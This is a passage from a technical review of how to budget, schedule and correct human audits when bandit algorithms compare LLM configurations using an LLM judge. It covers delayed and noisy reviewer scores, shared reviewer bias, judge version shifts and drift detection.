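CABS-D needs a true reward in every round, which is impractical when an expert has to supply it. Other contextual methods query for feedback in only some rounds, but they have no judge, so they get no information about a reply's quality in the other rounds.

In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, the timing of the requests follows a schedule, and the uncertainty term decides which reply to score. If the budget is $m$ scores for $T$ prompts, the algorithm asks for one score each time a model has answered $T/m$ more prompts. It looks back over all the prompts that the model has answered without receiving a score, and picks the one that increases the determinant of $V_a$ the most. Since

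$$\det(V_a + xx^\top) = \det(V_a)\left(1 + x^\top V_a^{-1}x\right)$$

this is the prompt with the largest uncertainty term. An arm with 100 scored refunds and 4 scored faults would next get a score on a fault. If some models' replies cost more to evaluate, the algorithm waits proportionally longer between requests for them.

The method assumes that feedback from a person or a stronger LLM is as good as a human's. It also relies heavily on the linear model. The algorithm doesn't draw its requests at random, so the team has no audit probabilities to correct for its choice of unusual prompts. This does no harm if scores follow a linear pattern, but otherwise the fitted line will suit the unusual prompts better than the common ones.

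A simulation with 60,000 prompts from Nectar and six models compared the proposed method with one that scores the current prompt whenever it is time to ask.

| Scores bought | Regret, looking back | Regret, current prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,583 | 3,790 |
| 5,000 | 2,296 | 3,021 |
| 10,000 | 1,839 | 2,538 |
| 20,000 | 1,568 | 2,091 |

Looking back reduced regret by 5% with 1,000 scores and by 28% with 10,000. It did not help when each request revealed the scores of all six models. With 1,000 such requests, its regret was 673, compared with 632 for using the current prompt. No people gave scores in these experiments. The researchers fitted each model's weights to GPT-4's rankings, so the simulated rewards seem to have followed a linear pattern by design.

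### Asking when the choice is uncertain

Uncertainty can also decide when to ask. Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, use the entropy of the algorithm's choice probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\log\pi(a \mid x)$$

With five arms, $H$ is 1.61 if all are equally likely and 0.22 if one has a probability of 96% and the others 1% each. The algorithm asks an expert whenever $H$ exceeds a threshold. The expert either recommends arms for the algorithm to choose from or penalizes the algorithm for choosing an arm the expert wouldn't recommend.

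Entropy measures how undecided the algorithm is, not how much it has left to learn. If two arms are equally good for a request, the algorithm may keep splitting its choices evenly between them, with an entropy of 0.69, and keep querying human evaluators even though their answers make no difference. An algorithm that strongly favors the wrong arm has low entropy and never queries them. The threshold also has to suit the problem. Seraj and colleagues found it by trying several values on each dataset, and a support team would need human scores to do the same.

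Seraj and colleagues simulated the experts from the labels in three public datasets, where each arm was a possible label for an item. A simulated expert gave correct advice with a fixed probability between 20% and 80%. The algorithms asked for advice on fewer than 30% of training steps and had less regret than two existing methods, but this comparison used the expert accuracy that had worked best for each algorithm, which favours the new method. More accurate experts did not always help. In one case, average regret was lower with an expert who was right 20% of the time (101) than with one who was right 80% of the time (140). Seraj and colleagues suggest that poor advice makes an algorithm explore more. If so, the algorithm was exploring too little to begin with, and a team could correct that without using bad advice.

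A better test compares the two leading arms directly. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) uses one in a robot that feeds people with limited mobility. For each piece of food, the robot either chooses one of six ways to pick it up or asks the user which to use. To decide, it subtracts the lower bound for the best action from the upper bound for the second-best. If the estimates are 0.80 ± 0.10 for the best and 0.70 ± 0.15 for the second-best, the result is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15, the most the robot could lose by trusting its current ranking of the two. The robot asks if this exceeds the predicted burden of another question, multiplied by a scaling factor. This threshold resembles a fee for paid observations, but it changes with how many questions the user has recently answered and how hard they were.

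Banerjee and colleagues first measured how burdensome questions were in a study of 106 participants, 14 of whom had limited mobility. They then tested the robot with 19 users, who answered its questions. It succeeded 26% more often than LinUCB, which asked no questions, and increased users' workload 47% less than a robot that always asked. The method assumes that the user names the best action. That is reasonable for picking up a slice of banana, but a support expert who reads one reply can't easily tell which of five configurations would have written the best one.

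### Asking which of two answers is better

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to give one a score. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, apply an uncertainty test to such comparisons, adapting it from a 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues. Each answer to a prompt has a list of $d$ features, $\phi$, and its quality is a linear function of them. The probability that a person prefers the first answer depends on the difference in quality. The algorithm asks only if

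$$\sqrt{(\phi_1-\phi_2)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\phi_1-\phi_2)} > \Gamma$$

where $\Sigma$ plays the role of $V_a$ and sums over the pairs that people have already compared. Below the threshold $\Gamma$, the algorithm acts on its current estimate and learns nothing from the round.

The number of queries is limited because each one reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs. If every comparison involved just one feature, as in the refund example, a threshold of 0.1 would allow about 100 queries per feature and then none. In general, the limit is of order $d/\Gamma^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. To keep regret low, the threshold must be proportional to $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest nonzero gap between the best answer and any other, over all prompts. The number of queries is then at most of order

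$$\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

and regret is at most of order $d^2/\Delta$. Neither grows with the number of rounds.

The team has to give the algorithm the smallest gap, $\Delta$, or try several values. With $d = 3$ features and a gap of 0.1, $d^2/\Delta^2$ is 900. With 40 features and a gap of 0.05, it is 640,000, far more queries than an expert could answer. One kind of prompt with two nearly equal answers is enough to make $\Delta$ tiny, even though choosing the wrong one would hardly matter. A support team would do better to set the threshold based on the loss it is willing to accept.

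Ji, He and Gu also tested ADPO, a practical version for training a language model on preferences, using about 62,000 stored pairs of answers. If the model gave either answer more than about an 82% chance of being preferred, ADPO used the model's own prediction as the label. Otherwise, it looked up the stored label. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks.

| Training method | Stored labels used | Average score |
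|---|---|---|
| Standard training, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Standard training, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Uncertain pairs only, without predicted labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

ADPO did slightly better than standard training with about half the labels. Its advantage came from adding the model's own predictions and doesn't seem to come from choosing uncertain pairs. Standard training lost only 0.06 points when it stopped after 35,700 labels, and training on the uncertain pairs alone did worse than this shortened run. Nearly all of ADPO's advantage was on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, and its average score on the other five was lower than standard training's. The stored labels may have come from GPT-4, whose ratings were used to train the original Zephyr model, although the paper describes the labels as human preferences.

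A team that also has a judge could keep the audit floor and raise the audit probability when the leading arms are close for a request. This is needed for routing in addition to Neyman allocation, because a large judge error matters only on requests where it could change which arm is chosen. The team should not use any of these thresholds as a strict rule for audits, since that would remove the floor.

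## What if the human evaluations are late, inconsistent or wrong?

The corrections and guarantees so far treat a human score as the truth and mostly assume that it arrives as soon as the algorithm requests it. An expert who grades fifty replies a day will return many scores hours or days later. Two experts may grade the same reply differently, and the judge, the rubric and the customers' requests can change during an evaluation.

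### Scores that arrive late

Averaging only the scores that have come back can give a misleading estimate. Suppose the team requests 100 audits, in which good replies score 1 and bad ones score 0. The 60 good replies take a day to grade, and the 40 bad ones take five days because the expert has to work out what went wrong. After two days, the returned scores average 1.0, but the true average is 0.6.

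Ao and colleagues avoid this by keeping every judged reply in the calculation and allowing for the worst that the pending audits could reveal. A residual lies between −1 and 1, and its weight is at most $1/p$, where $p$ is the audit floor. If an arm has $n$ judged replies and $P$ pending audits, those audits can change its estimate by at most

$$\frac{P}{pn}$$

PP-LUCB adds this amount to each side of the arm's interval. If all the scores had returned, the original interval would contain the true mean with the stated probability. The pending scores can't move the estimate by more than the added amount, so the wider interval contains the mean with at least that probability. The algorithm's error guarantee therefore still holds, even if bad replies take longer to grade.

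With a floor of 0.1, 20 pending audits among 1,000 judged replies add 0.2 to each side of the interval. This hardly matters for PP-LUCB's published intervals, which are already very wide at that point, but it would matter for the narrower intervals a team would want in practice. With those, a team might detect a gap of 0.1 after about 9,000 replies per arm, but 100 pending audits would then add 0.11 to each side, more than the gap itself. The team could halve the extra width by using the judge scores, since a reply that the judge scored 0.9 can only have a residual between −0.9 and 0.1. It could also pause new evaluations until the queue is empty.

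An audit whose result never arrives stays in $P$ forever. If the team audits replies at the floor rate of 10% and 5% of those audits get lost, the extra term settles at 0.05 and shrinks no further. Ao and colleagues therefore assume a maximum delay in their proof that the algorithm eventually stops.

In the March 2026 version, Ao and colleagues prove that if every audit returns within 10 rounds, the algorithm reaches its decision at most 10 rounds later than it would without delays. The proof compares two runs that choose the same arms and request the same audits, but a real algorithm chooses arms using the scores it has received, so delays can change its later choices. The proof also seems to need the algorithm to recheck earlier rounds as their audits return, because the latest rounds may still have audits pending. Ao and colleagues say in the March version that delays leave the monetary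 cost unchanged, but in the November version they recognise that delays can change the number of audits and the total cost.

The March version also reports 60 trials with delayed audits, and PP-LUCB picked the better model in all of them. The table shows the results for three kinds of delay, with 20 trials each.

| Delay | Median extra rounds | 95th percentile | Runs where the intervals held |
|---|---|---|---|
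| 0 to 10 rounds, all equally likely | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Random, about 2.3 rounds on average | 1 | 4 | 95% |
| Usually short, but up to 50 rounds | 3 | 12 | 95% |

The comparison was extremely easy because it used the same two models as the earlier test of audit rules, with a gap of 0.93 between them. It covered only 14 maths problems. A program that checked answers against a key stood in for the human, and the judge also saw the correct answer. The delays tested were short. A team that evaluates 1,000 replies a day and gets its grades the next day has a delay of about 1,000 rounds, 20 times the longest in the test.

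### When more audits slow the decision

The delays in those trials did not depend on how many audits the algorithm requested. With real reviewers, each request lengthens the queue for the next one. Ao and colleagues simulate this queue in the November 2026 version with four configurations whose success rates are 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50. Reviewers take one unit of time to grade a success and five to grade a failure, so an average audit takes 2.6 units. The algorithm must find a configuration whose success rate is within 0.05 of the best, using at most 20,000 replies.

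Unlike PP-LUCB, this experiment handles delays by using each configuration's corrected scores in the order they were submitted and stopping at the first one still waiting for a grade. It needs no allowance for pending audits, but one slow audit holds back all the later scores for that configuration.

The table shows how many of 200 runs reached a decision. The number in brackets is the work arriving per reviewer, where 1 is the most a reviewer can handle.

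| Replies per time unit | Reviewers | 40% audited | 70% audited | All audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 183 (0.62) | 199 (1.09) | 133 (1.56) |
| 0.6 | 2 | 183 (0.31) | 200 (0.55) | 200 (0.78) |
| 1.1 | 1 | 165 (1.14) | 16 (2.00) | 0 (2.86) |
| 1.1 | 2 | 183 (0.57) | 200 (1.00) | 169 (1.43) |

More auditing helped as long as the reviewers could roughly keep up. Auditing far more than that delayed or prevented a decision. In the worst case, an average of 13,005 audits were still waiting when the replies ran out, and finishing them would have taken almost twice as long as the run. Even so, all 1,831 runs that reached a decision picked a configuration within 0.05 of the best.

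A team with one expert who grades fifty replies a day can audit at most 5% of 1,000 daily replies. If the team evaluates only 500 replies a day, the same expert can audit 10% of them, and each audit has half the weight. The algorithm can also lower the audit probability when the queue is long, as long as it keeps the probability at or above the floor and records the value it used.

### Reviewers who disagree at random

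Two reviewers can give the same reply 0.7 and 0.5 without either being biased. If such differences average zero for every reply, the corrected estimate still converges to the right value, but it needs more human scores to do so.

Cohen's kappa gives a rough idea of how many more human scores are needed. If two reviewers pass about the same share of replies and their errors are independent, their kappa equals the share of the variance in one reviewer's scores that comes from real differences between replies, and the rest is reviewer noise. The table shows how many human scores give the same precision as 100 scores from reviewers with no noise. It assumes that judge scores are plentiful and have a correlation of 0.9 with the average score a reply would get from many reviewers.

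| Kappa between reviewers | Without the judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100 | 19 |
| 0.87 | 115 | 34 |
| 0.80 | 125 | 44 |
| 0.72 | 139 | 58 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 119 |

Noise in the human scores does more harm when the algorithm uses an LLM judge, because the judge can predict a reply's quality but not the random error in its human score. At a kappa of 0.80, the judge reduces the number of human scores needed by 65% instead of 81%. Even a perfect judge could reduce it by no more than the kappa, so at 0.50 the reduction would be at most half.

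The middle rows are close to recent measurements of agreement between human annotators. The 0.87 row roughly matches the result for Meguimtsop and colleagues' annotators, who identified refusals, and the 0.80 row matches the result for Han and colleagues' annotators. The latter had relevant expertise, passed a pilot phase and attended weekly evaluation sessions, so an ordinary support team may well do worse. Agreement was lower for a more subjective label in *DART* (2026), where two annotators decided whether each of 200 samples was a case of "harm drift". Their kappa was 0.72, and the LLM judge's kappa with them was 0.66.

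Asking two reviewers to grade every audited reply is usually a poor use of their time. At a kappa of 0.80, double grading would take 63 grades to match the precision of 44 grades on different replies, because a second grade on one reply gives no information about the others. The team still needs to grade some replies twice to learn how much its reviewers disagree.

### Preferences that reviewers share

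A bias that all the reviewers share changes what the algorithm optimizes. Suppose configuration A solves 80% of customers' problems and B solves 76%, but the reviewers like B's long, polite replies and pass 82% of them. The corrected estimates settle at 0.80 for A and 0.82 for B, and more audits make the algorithm more likely to choose B, the worse configuration. If the judge had correctly scored B at 0.76, the correction would add an error of 0.06. No method that corrects the judge towards human scores can remove this error, because such a method treats those scores as the truth.

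Differences between individual reviewers are easier to deal with. Suppose one reviewer scores everything 0.1 too low and another 0.1 too high. If the first grades all of A's replies and the second grades all of B's, the comparison is off by 0.2, five times the true gap. If the team assigns replies to reviewers at random, these differences add noise but don't favor A or B on average. Random assignment doesn't remove a preference that both reviewers share.

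High agreement does not show that the reviewers are right, either. Han and colleagues' annotators had a reference answer for every question, but needed only 80% accuracy in the pilot to qualify for the main task. If neither the judge nor the support expert can see the refund policy, both may miss an invented refund rule. The residual is then zero, so the algorithm counts the reply as evidence that the judge is accurate. Neyman allocation would then send fewer replies of that kind to the expert.

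Experts are most likely to misjudge replies when they lack the facts needed to check them, or when style affects their grades. Ao and colleagues mention preferences for certain writing styles and for conservative decisions, but leave correcting them to future research. A team can give its reviewers the policy and the customer's order history, and hide which configuration wrote each reply. It can also compare their grades with an outcome that doesn't depend on their opinion, such as whether the customer had to write again about the same problem.

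### A new judge version

Replacing the judge with a newer version can greatly change its scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) scored the same proposals with Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. Switching to 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, and 3.2 gave 93% of all proposals the same score. Newer judges are not necessarily stricter, according to the paper.

Applying an old judge's residuals to a new judge's scores can lead the team to the wrong configuration, even if the new judge is more accurate. Suppose the true averages of A and B are 0.80 and 0.76, the old judge overrated them by 0.08 and 0.02, and the new judge is perfectly accurate. If the team subtracts the old errors from the new scores, it gets 0.72 for A and 0.74 for B, so it would choose B even though A is better.

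If the judge is updated before a human evaluation arrives, the corrected scores remain unbiased as long as the algorithm keeps each residual (the difference between the human and judge scores) with the judge score it came from and continues to audit at random. Each reply's corrected score then equals the human score on average, whichever version of the judge scored it.

In their published guarantee, Ao and colleagues assume that the judge, the configurations and the population of requests stay fixed, and they call for a new evaluation if any of them changes. PP-LUCB's intervals treat an arm's average judge score and average residual as fixed, but a new judge changes both. Ao and colleagues' alternative, a single confidence sequence for the whole corrected score, should remain valid if the judge changes because it only requires the average human score to stay the same.

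### A new rubric or new requests

A change in the rubric or the requests is harder to handle because it changes the average human score. Even if it affects every arm equally, it can reverse the arms' estimated ranking, since a bandit samples different arms at different times.

Suppose arm A averages 0.76 and arm B averages 0.80, and then a stricter rubric lowers both by 0.10. The algorithm collected 80% of A's scores before the change but only 20% of B's. Pooling all the scores gives 0.74 for A and 0.72 for B, so A looks better although B was ahead under both rubrics. Comparing the arms separately before and after the change would avoid this mistake. If the new rubric affects the arms differently, the team has to regrade the old replies or discard their scores.

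If only the mix of requests changes, the team can still use its old audits by estimating scores separately for each kind of request. In the routing example, A scores 0.80 on refunds and 0.70 on technical faults, while B scores 0.70 and 0.80. If 70% of requests are about refunds, A averages 0.77 and B 0.73. If that share falls to 30%, A averages 0.73 and B 0.77. Ao and colleagues show how to combine the confidence intervals for each kind of request, using fixed weights, into a valid interval for the chosen mix. The guarantee fails if the requests within a category also change, for example because a new product breaks in a new way.

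Discarding all the old data and starting again restores the guarantee but requires more audits. Each new evaluation has its own chance of error, so with three evaluations at 5% each, the chance of at least one wrong choice can be as high as 15%. The team should also use only data collected after it decides to restart. If it instead picks a past date when the scores seem to have changed, that choice depends on the same data as the new intervals, and the stated error rate no longer applies.

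### How to notice a change

Falling scores could mean that the system has got worse or that the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates these possibilities with an anchor set, a fixed set of items with fixed human labels. The current judge scores the anchors repeatedly, and a sequential test checks whether its scores have moved relative to the labels. Since the items and labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can cause such a shift. At $0.01 per judge call, checking 200 anchors costs $2.

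For a bandit, the anchors should include replies from every arm, because a new judge may favour some arms. An anchor set can't show whether the judge handles a new kind of request badly or whether the reviewers have changed. The team could check for changes in the reviewers by occasionally having them rate old replies again.

Routine random audits can catch changes that the anchors miss. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), people rate about 300 explanations every week, with extra weight on newer catalogue items. The judge passes if it performs no more than two standard deviations below the average rater, where the standard deviation measures disagreement among raters. If it fails, the team adjusts its rubric and reviews the new version by hand before using it. The judge passed every week of a large online test, so the test provided no evidence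 about whether this repair works.

This tolerance avoids penalizing the judge for cases that people also find hard, but it makes a worsening judge harder to notice when the raters disagree. Passing the check also doesn't guarantee that the judge ranks the arms correctly. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, 300 random audits measure the judge's average error to within about 0.034. Splitting them among five configurations leaves 60 audits each, enough to measure each configuration's error only to within about 0.076. A new bias could therefore easily reverse a gap of 0.04 between two configurations before a weekly check detected it.
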